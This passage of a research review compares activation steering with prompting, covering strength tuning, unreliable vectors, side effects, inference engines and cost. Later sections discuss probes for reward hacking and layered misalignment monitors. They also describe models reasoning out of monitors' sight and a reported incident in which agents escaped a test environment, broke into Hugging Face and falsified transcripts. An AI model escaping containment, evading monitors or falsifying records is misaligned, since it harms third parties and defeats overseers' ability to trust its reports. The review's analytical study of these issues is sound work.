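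But one blunt phrase is a poor test of what prompts can do against safety training. The jailbreaks that Lu and colleagues used usually got harmful replies from other open models through wording alone. The personality prompts above made both Llama models score high on evil, sycophancy and hallucination at once, so a prompt for an unwelcome trait doesn't always fail. None of these comparisons includes prompts by someone who was trying hard, which a study would need in order to show that an edit succeeds where prompts fail. It would also help to test a combination like Turner and colleagues' eloquent mathematics, where the supposed obstacle is the training text rather than a refusal, but none of the comparisons does this either.

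### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and prompting depends on abilities that grow with size. The few comparisons across sizes have mixed results. Braun and colleagues found that vectors gave stronger control than prompts on small models and about equal control on large ones. Both methods improved with size, but prompting improved more. Larger models also kept their summaries coherent at vector strengths that made smaller models' summaries incoherent.

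On concept steering, RePS trailed prompting by about the same proportion on three models. It reached 83% of prompting's score on Gemma-2-9B, 83% on Gemma-3-12B (1.230 against 1.486) and 82% on Gemma-3-27B (1.269 against 1.547). Wu, Yu and colleagues used only 100 concepts for the two Gemma-3 models and allowed replies six times as long, so those figures aren't strictly comparable with the Gemma-2 figure. A version of RePS that edits several directions at once beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B but scored only 0.436 on Gemma-3-27B. The researchers think a more thorough search for settings might have helped.

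On the Gemma-2-9B subsets of *AxBench*, only PSR and HyperSteer matched or beat prompting. Their published comparisons stop at that size, so it is unclear whether they would keep up with prompting on a model ten or a hundred times as large. The trend in prompting scores gives some reason to doubt it, but the trend in resistance to hostile users suggests they might.

The six studies also don't test long reasoning. The Qwen 3 models in the summarisation study can reason before answering, but a 300-token limit left little room for it. A model that reasons can restate its instructions and check a draft against them, which should make prompting more effective. A constant edit would act on every step of the reasoning as well as on the answer, and small errors might build up. Xu and colleagues restricted their tests to one target in a single exchange, and none of the studies tests an agent that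 uses tools to work on a task for hours, which is now a common way of using the strongest models.

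## Where activation edits fail

The summaries, the *AxBench* scores and the rhyme edit already gave reasons to doubt premise 3, that one can change the target and leave the rest intact. Edits can also do nothing, push the output the wrong way, or change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Some of these failures have known remedies. Others, which seem to come from how later layers process an edited activation, are harder to fix.

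### Finding a strength that works

In May 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, because researchers had amplified an SAE feature for it. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to do the same with the Eiffel Tower in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. He found one feature in layer 15 that clearly responded to the tower, added its direction at a range of strengths, and gave the model 50 instructions at each strength. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 2 on each of the three criteria from *AxBench*.

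| Strength | Mentions the tower | Follows the instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | about 2 | about 2 |
| Best, about half the activation's norm | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Strong | falls again | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The harmonic mean peaked at about 0.45. As with the low *AxBench* scores, this means that more than half of the replies failed completely on at least one criterion, even at the best strength. Stronger edits produced text like "E E E E". *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a post about a commercial steering tool, includes a similar example, a story about a magical forest that was steered to be more creative and began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark ideas".

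The best strength also depends on the prompt. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When he asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked well.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the rise and fall with a simplified model. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of word $z$ without the edit. Let $M(z)$ be the average log probability of $z$ after texts with the target property, minus the average after texts without it. Adding a difference-in-means vector at strength $\alpha$ then gives

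$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Take three words with invented values, for an edit towards joy:

| Word | $M$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "joyful" | 2 | 1% | 60% | 94% |
| "nice" | 1 | 9% | 27% | 6% |
| "the" | 0 | 90% | 13% | 0.4% |

As the strength increases, a word gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with the strength, so "nice" first gains probability and then loses it. Eventually only the word with the highest $M$ is left, and the model repeats it. The strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on $p(z)$, and therefore on the prompt, which fits Louapre's experience.

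In a real transformer, each later block rescales its input, so the amount it can add to the residual stream stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. At very large strengths, the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested eleven models and found the peaks they had predicted for individual words. The share of replies showing the target mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely next token.

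They also show that, for small $\alpha$, steering increases the model's text-prediction loss roughly in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so halving a weak edit cuts the increase to about a quarter. Their conclusion that steering always hurts performance is less alarming than it sounds, because the theory assumes a perfectly trained model, which any change can only make worse. Also, a model edited to sound joyful is supposed to predict ordinary web text less well.

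Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found the same rise and fall across 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, while coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength increased. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If the steering average covers all the strengths they tried, up to 20, it overstates the damage at a sensible strength. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also reports a single peak, and sometimes uses a less effective strength because the most effective one did worse on checks for side effects.

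The best remedy is to decide first how much quality loss is acceptable. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the strength at which the text starts to degenerate, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality loss within a fixed limit. Similarly, for their comparison at equal coherence, Heyman and Vandeputte used a binary search over strengths from 0 to 10 to find the one that gave the target coherence. Better vectors also help. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those built from more examples kept improving as the strength increased.

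Prompts have no comparable breaking point in these studies. Louapre instructed the model in a system prompt to always mention the Eiffel Tower, whatever the topic, and this prompt did better overall than his best edit. A badly worded prompt is more likely to have too little effect than to ruin the text.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even at a well-chosen strength, a vector can help on one input and hurt on another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens with contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 36 datasets, one per behaviour, made up of questions with one answer $y^+$ that shows the behaviour and another $y^-$ that doesn't. For each dataset, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The measure was the difference between the scores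 the model gives the two answers before softmax:

$$m(x) = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

Averaged over the datasets, the edit raised $m$, as intended, but it lowered $m$ on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. At 50%, the vector is as likely to push an answer away from the behaviour as towards it. These counts include shifts too small to change any answer, and they come from one old model with the edit always in the same layer, so we can't use them to estimate how often a carefully tuned edit would backfire in use.

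Two properties of the training activations predict which behaviours can be steered reliably. One is how closely the individual differences point in the same direction. Each question $i$ gives a difference $d_i$ between its two activations, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Braun and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between each $d_i$ and $v$. With two questions, for example, differences of $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ average to $(2, 0)$, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with that average. Differences of $(2, 6)$ and $(2, -6)$ have the same average, but their cosine similarity with it is only 0.32, so the steering vector is a poor match for either question.

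The other predictor is separability along the vector. Braun and colleagues project the activations onto the line through the two group means and compare the distance between the means with the spread around them:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sigma}$$

When the two groups have means of 1 and −1, a spread of 0.25 gives $d' = 8$, and the groups are clearly separate. A spread of 2 gives $d' = 1$. The groups then overlap heavily, so moving an activation a fixed distance along the line doesn't reliably carry it from one group to the other.

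How the vector was built mattered much less. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of training prompt, with and without instructions and worked examples. The vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but they worked about equally well and tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that a single direction is too simple an approximation for some behaviours. It adds that vectors carry over poorly to prompts that differ from those used to build them.

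Both predictors come from the training activations, so anyone can compute them before editing and discard an unpromising vector. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the separation of the training examples and steering success, which seems to contradict this. But they did not divide the separation by the spread, and two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap. They also describe the quantity once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear what their result rules out.

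The type of behaviour also seems to matter. In Bas and Novak's comparison, vectors slightly beat a one-line persona prompt on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but did far worse on impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't supply facts about a person. This is plausible, though some categories ranked differently when they varied the vectors' strength, with personas such as pirates peaking higher than personality traits.

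Prompts also fail on some inputs, as when models ignored instructions in Heyman and Vandeputte's formatting tests. But an ignored instruction usually leaves the output about the same as it would have been without it, while a vector that has the opposite of its intended effect makes the output worse. None of these studies measures how often instructions also have the opposite effect.

### Methods that work on some models

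Researchers usually introduce a steering method with results from a few models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods are activation edits meant to replace worked examples in a prompt, for tasks such as giving antonyms, naming capitals or translating words.

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a selected group of attention heads, with the averages taken over prompts that contain ten worked examples. It is added to an activation in a prompt without examples. A task vector is simpler. It is an activation from a prompt with five examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt with none.

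Da Silva and colleagues built new vectors for every model, so they tested whether the method works across models, which is easier than making the same vector work across models. They compared each model's accuracy after editing with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Edit | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All of it |
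|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even with the best layer, strength and number of heads found by searching, the function vector came within 10% of the prompt's accuracy in only about half of the cases. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best settings for each combination, with only 50 test items per task.

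The function vector method is based on the assumption that a few attention heads carry the task. In the original study, using more than ten heads made little difference in GPT-J. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, an eighth of the total. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found nothing that explained where the methods fail.

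The third method, DoLa, adjusts word probabilities instead of activations. It uses the logit lens to compare the probabilities at an earlier layer with the final ones, and favours words whose probability has grown, on the theory that correct facts emerge gradually in the later layers. On a test of truthful answers, it raised the original Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.52 but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.63 to 0.46. In the models the researchers examined, correct and incorrect answers became likely at the same layer, so the comparison does not distinguish them well.

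Some of these results are encouraging for editing. The search more than doubled the share of function vectors that reached 90%, and task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

Prompts also transfer imperfectly between models, as the persona instructions did from Llama to Qwen. But adapting an edit takes more work than rewording a few sentences of a prompt, because it requires collecting new activations and repeating the search.

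### One direction, several behaviours

Most of the methods described so far rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. It usually comes with two more specific claims, that the length along a direction represents the intensity of the concept and that adding two directions represents both concepts together. These claims are why people expect a stronger edit to produce more of the same effect, and two edits to produce both effects.

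Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports an experiment against each claim. He trained steering vectors by gradient descent to make desired responses likely, while penalizing drift from the unedited model. In the first experiment, he found one direction that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and for that task alone. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. If a vector's length determined the intensity of a behaviour, the four strengths would have produced four degrees of the same behaviour.

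In the second experiment, he trained two vectors, each to steer the model toward a different task. When he added both at once, the model performed an unrelated third task instead of either one.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the amounts of two directions in an activation, and suppose that a later feed-forward block computes

$$A = \max(x_1 - x_2, 0), \quad B = \max(x_2 - x_1, 0), \quad C = \max(x_1 + x_2 - 1, 0)$$

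and that $A$, $B$ and $C$ each trigger a different behaviour. One unit of the first direction gives $A = 1$ and nothing else, and one unit of the second gives only $B = 1$. One unit of each gives $A = B = 0$ and $C = 1$. The same kind of threshold can make one direction do several things. If one behaviour switches on above a strength of 1, and another switches on above 3 and suppresses the first, then strengths of 2 and 5 have different effects.

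One could object that these vectors are unnatural, since Hewitt used gradient descent specifically to find odd ones. A difference-in-means vector or an SAE direction might behave better because it comes from the model's own activations.

Hewitt disagrees, arguing that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better with less damage. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness matters to define it precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly and that this is interesting, but he objects to relying on it.

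His answer shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle how common the problem is. For ordinary contrastive vectors, evidence from Bigelow and colleagues and Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggests that increasing the strength does produce more of the target, up to a point. But the appeal to naturalness doesn't help the edits that compete best with prompts, because RePS, HyperSteer and PSR all use gradient descent. The random strengths used in RePS training should make a vector less likely to have different effects at different strengths. So a test at one strength is little evidence of what happens at another, and two edits that each passed alone still need to be tested together. Instructions can also interact, but people can at least read them and see whether they conflict.

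### Effects on other abilities and behaviours

Some edits make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the target. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool chooses several SAE features and sets their values. The study applied 14 such requests while two Llama models reasoned through 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A judge model scored how well the replies met the request (0 to 5) and their coherence (1 to 5).

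| | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 20 points on the smaller model and about 13 on the larger one, compared with prompting. In the worst case, the request to be educational, the smaller model got 25% correct, no better than guessing among four options. Part of the loss came from formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong and incoherent replies often lacked the tag.

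The prompt did not reduce accuracy, but it barely changed the behaviour, by 0.2 points on one model and 0.02 on the other. Several of the requested traits, such as being professional or analytical, are already typical of exam answers. Sprejer and colleagues therefore show that this edit lowers accuracy, but a prompt that changed the replies as much might have lowered it too. Other edits reduce accuracy much less. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, puts the usual loss on MMLU below 5%, and activation capping left scores on four benchmarks intact.

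Steering's side effects on a model's other behaviours are harder to prevent than its effects on exam scores. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for up to 52 behaviours on each of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They applied each vector at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text from degenerating, and had a judge model rate every reply from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. For each pair of behaviours, they measured how much steering the first changed the second.

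Between a third and a half of the pairs showed a reliable effect, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects per vector. A typical side effect shifted the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Most of the variation followed one pattern. For example, steering towards initiative also made explanations longer and replies less concise. A prompt asking for more initiative would probably cause some of these changes too, so not all of them are damage.

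Overlap between directions, as in the superposition hypothesis, seems to explain only part of these side effects, because overlap is symmetric and many of the side effects are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each reliably affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. The cosine similarity between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector nearly at right angles to the refusal direction may therefore still change how often the model refuses.

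So the side effects must depend largely on what later layers do with the edit. Ong and colleagues used this to forecast side effects without running any edits. From ordinary text, they learned how a change at the edited layer carries over to a layer four or five further on, then used probes to read the expected effect there. The forecasts got the direction right for 68% to 78% of the side effects flagged as large. Developers can use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but they are wrong too often to replace testing.

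An edit's side effects depend on the method as well as the target. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compared two methods for reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B. One also reduced a second kind, while the other made it worse. Conditional edits often kept the intended effect and disturbed fewer other behaviours.

Edits with a harmless purpose can also weaken a model's safety training. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a constrained form of steering lost at most about one percentage point of the intended effect on multiple-choice tests, so protecting against this doesn't have to make the edit much weaker.

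### Models that return to the task

An edit can also lose its effect partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while amplifying an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. It began by writing about standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the edit still running, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly correct explanation of probability that included a stray reference to a law of optics.

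The researchers set the strength for each feature so that first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. Without an edit, no restarts occurred in 7,892 replies. Steering with contrastive vectors built from Wikipedia gave a similar rate on the large model, so the effect isn't specific to SAE features. The count includes only restarts that the model announces in words, so it misses any unannounced return to the topic.

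Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, which suggests that it isn't detecting the edit in its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues had the model continue the off-topic openings without any edit, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the edited model in a matched test. The edit mostly hinders recovery, since about 95% of the restarts succeeded without it and only about half with it.

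It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards. Under the continuing edit, replies with no special opening scored 8.7 for relevance, continuations of an equally long on-topic passage scored 30.4, and text the model wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the on-topic text accounts for about half of the recovery. The rest may partly reflect selection, since they took these restarts from replies that had improved but did not select the comparison passages that way.

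The researchers also found 26 features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic replies. Setting these to zero cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while removing random features didn't reduce successful recoveries. So the features contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

Recovery at these rates is a small problem for most uses, since the edit kept working in the great majority of replies. An edit that changes only the tone may also never trigger recovery, because the model has no off-topic text to react to. But none of the five models was trained in long reasoning, and McKenzie and colleagues note that models with such training often correct themselves partway through even without an edit. It is unclear how well an edit would keep working over thousands of tokens of that kind of reasoning.

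Prompts can fail in a similar way when later text overrides an instruction. A reader commenting on *Mind the Coherence Gap* raised this problem for prompt injection, where text that the model reads during a task contains instructions. The commenter hoped that a continuing edit would be harder to override. The RePS tests gave this some support, though the attacks there targeted only the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues came closer to testing a message against an edit when they added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was off-topic. On Llama-3.3-70B, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. One sentence from a user can therefore weaken an edit, although about 85% of the replies still did not recover.

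## Access, cost and use in deployed systems

A user may need only a text box to weaken an edit, but making one requires the model's weights or a service that exposes its activations. It also requires software that can change an activation while the model runs, a steering vector built for that exact model, and enough test questions to choose a layer and a strength. A prompt requires none of this, so whether premise 5 holds depends mostly on who wants to make the edit.

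### Who can get at the activations

Most people use the strongest models through services that take in and return text, images or files. As of early December 2026, none of the main commercial services for Claude, GPT or Gemini seems to let customers read or edit activations. Providers have reasons to withhold this access, since customers might edit activations to remove a model's refusals, and reading activations would presumably help competitors copy the model.

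Anyone with the hardware can download an open model and edit it. For others, Neuronpedia runs several open models and lets visitors steer them in a browser. It also hosts a demonstration of the J++ lens on Qwen3.6-27B, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey released with their code. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's service for NLA descriptions, which covers one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, a user can make 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. The resulting limit of 1,920 activations an hour covers one long reply, which is enough for research but not for monitoring a product.

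Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a commercial steering service that Goodfire offered for two Llama models. The menu on Goodfire's website, where the company published *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), now lists a single product, Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. This suggests that Goodfire no longer offers Auto Steer, though a menu is weak evidence.

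### Edits inside an inference engine

Even someone who has a model's weights may be unable to edit its activations, because their software may not allow it. Companies serve models through inference engines, programs that process many users' requests at once. Ko and Chen (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v0* that vLLM, one of the most popular open-source engines, restricts access to a model's internal states, which prevents activation steering. Researchers have usually used Hugging Face Transformers instead, a library that allows edits but runs much more slowly.

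Ko and Chen of IBM Research wrote a plug-in that lets vLLM edit a model's activations. In a later presentation, *vLLM.hook* (2026), they timed a steering task on Phi-3-mini. It took 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers and about 2.7 seconds in vLLM with the plug-in, nearly the same as in vLLM without steering.

Serving different edits to different users is harder because an engine saves time by stacking the tokens of many requests into one matrix and multiplying it by the model's weights. If one request has seven tokens and another has five, the matrix has twelve rows. If only the second user wants a cheerful tone, the engine must add the steering vector only to rows 8 to 12. The rows also change at every step, as some replies end and new requests arrive.

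*vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets one batch mix steered requests, requests with probes and ordinary ones. It looks up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch, then adds a vector only to the rows of requests that specify one. The plug-in also works when a model is spread over several machines. On Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 conversations in about four and a half minutes, using four machines with four graphics processors (GPUs) each. It currently covers only the residual stream, where most of the edits described here act.

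In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* extracted activations from one layer about eight times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers. This was still around 20% slower than running vLLM without extraction. Extraction may be slower than steering because the engine has to copy the activations out, whereas a steering vector is already in memory and only has to be added.

A constant edit can also do without a plug-in. If everyone who uses a copy of the model should get the same vector at every token, one can add $\alpha v$ as a fixed term to the output of one feed-forward block:

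$$x^{l} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid}}) + \alpha v$$

This method has the same effect as steering at layer $l$, but it changes the model's parameters, so the operator can no longer switch the edit on for one user and off for another. Conditional edits and edits to a few chosen tokens can't be made this way.

So the engine is no longer much of an obstacle. Premise 5 holds for open models, including some of the largest, but not for customers of the closed services, and better engines won't change that.

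### What an edit costs

One argument for editing is that a vector is cheaper to run than an instruction. Take a model built like Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, or 16 billion in all. Reading a 500-token instruction therefore costs

$$2 \times 8 \times 10^9 \times 500 = 8 \times 10^{12}$$

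or 8 trillion operations. If the instruction is the same for every user, the engine can do this once and keep the keys and values.

Each token of the reply must still attend to the stored tokens of the instruction. In this model, comparing a new token's queries with one stored token and adding up the values takes about 16,000 operations per layer. A 500-token instruction therefore adds about 262 million operations per reply token across 32 layers. Adding a steering vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token.

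| | Operations before the reply | Extra operations per token of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 500-token instruction, new each time | 8 trillion | 262 million |
| 500-token instruction, cached | almost none | 262 million |
| Steering vector, one layer | none | 4,096 |
| Linear probe, one layer | none | about 8,200 |
| NLA description of each token | none | up to 8 trillion |

The vector adds about 64,000 times fewer operations than the cached instruction. But the model needs 16 billion operations to produce the token even without either, so the instruction adds only 1.6%. *On representation steering* therefore argues that the saving is too small to justify editing. Some of its percentages don't follow from its own formulas, but its conclusion holds in this example as long as the instruction is cached.

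The vector also needs about 8,000 times less memory, taking up 8 kilobytes compared with about 66 megabytes for the instruction's keys and values. Here too, an engine can share one stored copy of the keys and values among all users who get the same instruction.

Finding the vector also takes computation. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 400 replies per feature to choose a strength. At 200 tokens per reply, that would take this model about 1.3 quadrillion operations, not counting the judge model or a search over layers. The edit would save that much computation after 160 requests if the model otherwise had to read a new 500-token instruction each time, or after about 24,000 replies if the instruction were cached. Neither figure is large for a busy service, and a GPU that generates many replies at once could produce the 400 in well under a minute. The larger burden is probably collecting examples,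 checking for side effects and repeating all this for the next model. Prompts need testing too, but anyone can revise one in a text editor.

Some of that work may be avoidable, because each neuron in a feed-forward block already adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use these vectors to steer open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses a neuron based on the passages that activate it and what it contributes to the output. They report that these vectors steer about as well as trained ones and require neither labelled examples nor a sparse autoencoder. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

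The computation required varies far more among readouts than among edits. A probe takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation. An NLA uses a copy of the model to generate a description of up to about 500 tokens, so describing a single activation can take as much computation as reading the whole instruction. Describing every token of a reply would take up to 500 times the computation of writing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens per transcript when they looked for evaluation awareness. Describing that many tokens of a 1,000-token reply from this model would still take up to 25 times the computation of writing the reply. These figures exclude the computation needed to train the NLA.

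### Monitoring and investigating with activations

Cost affects how developers monitor their models. They usually have a second language model read the first one's text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter on safety research, this can double the cost of running the system if the second model is about as capable as the first. Probes add almost nothing to the cost because they use activations the model has already computed. Combining probes with a language-model classifier can cut both the cost and the error rate.

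OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes form the bottom layer, called layer zero. The layers above are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. Running the cheapest check first makes sense if most activity is harmless, since the expensive checks can then be limited to a small part of it.

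Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. The company built probes for reward hacking and says that probes can detect it in real time and at scale. A monitor works even if the signal doesn't cause the cheating, which is one reason reading activations is easier to put to use than editing them.

Besides probes, Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This seems right, given how often NLA descriptions contain false details.

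Demand for such tools comes partly from the limits of monitoring written reasoning. Developers have relied on reading what a model writes before it acts, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more. Monitors that read activations may not catch what text monitors miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (December 2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

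Developers also use readouts to find out why a model misbehaved, as when they traced Claude's Russian answers to faulty translation data. Lindsey mentions more recent investigations of cybersecurity incidents, which often depend on what the model had represented when it acted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this use more systematically, with a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with an NLA did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

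Even a developer with full access may not look at the activations. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reviewed the reports on the incident. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and it found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report contains the word "activation" or "interpretability".

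Henry concludes that, as far as the reports show, nobody read the model's internals. A word search can't rule this out, but it suggests that activations played no important part in the investigation. Preventing the break-in may not have required them either, since OpenAI says its monitor of written reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day earlier if it had been running. Henry also points to the limits of the tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which announced that the team was turning from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems, warned in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long reasoning.

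The uses described so far all involve reading activations rather than editing them. Developers' clearest practical use of editing is in testing. Anthropic, for example, suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated, and Nanda counts this case among the influences on his team's change of direction. There seems to be no public evidence that any major developer edits activations in the chatbots or agents it sells. Anthropic released the Golden Gate version of Claude to the public in 2024, but only as a brief demonstration. Companies don't publish everything about how they run their models, so such edits may exist, but a developer that had found them clearly better than prompts or training would have some reason to mention it.

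### Prompting, editing and fine-tuning compared

One explanation for the lack of activation edits in products is that anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, so editing has to compete with fine-tuning as well as prompting. Customers of a closed model have the most reason to want an alternative to prompting, but they can't edit its activations.

| | Prompting | Activation edit | Fine-tuning |
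|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any text interface | Weights or a service that exposes activations, and an engine that can change them | Weights, or a provider that offers training as a service |
| Data | None, or a few examples | From two prompts to a few hundred texts, plus replies for choosing layer and strength | Usually more than an edit |
| Reversibility | Delete the instruction | Stop the edit and clear the stored keys and values | Restore the old weights or unload the adapter |
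| Legibility to a reviewer | Readable text, though its effect still needs testing | A list of numbers that needs a readout or tests | Changed weights, though a reviewer can read the training data |
| Transfer to a new model | Reuse the text, perhaps reworded | Build a new vector and repeat the search | Reuse the data and train again |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Adapters weaken two of the usual arguments for editing activations over fine-tuning, because training one takes less computation than training the full model and an operator can remove it afterwards. Ko and Chen list LoRA, a common kind of adapter, among the features vLLM supports without their plug-in. An edit still has the advantage that its strength can change from one request to the next without training.

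Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compared the same three approaches using published results. They rate steering as easy to reverse but give it mixed ratings for usability and for how well several edits combine. They also rate two of three families of steering methods as reliable, but give prompting a mixed rating because small changes in wording can alter its effect. Steering's reliability ratings are hard to reconcile with Braun and colleagues' finding that contrastive vectors had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of test questions. Ostermann and colleagues based their ratings on what the literature commonly demonstrates, and papers that introduce a method tend to show it working.

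Legibility may matter most to an organisation that has to approve a change before its customers see it. A reviewer can notice that an instruction to be more cheerful also says to agree with the user, but a cheerfulness vector might have the same side effect without the reviewer being able to see it by inspecting the vector. Readouts could help by describing vectors in words. Lin and Chanin gave an NLA's verbalizer SAE directions instead of ordinary activations, and it sometimes described them reasonably. They call the experiment very unscientific and don't know why it works, so for now a reviewer would have to run the edited model and read its output.
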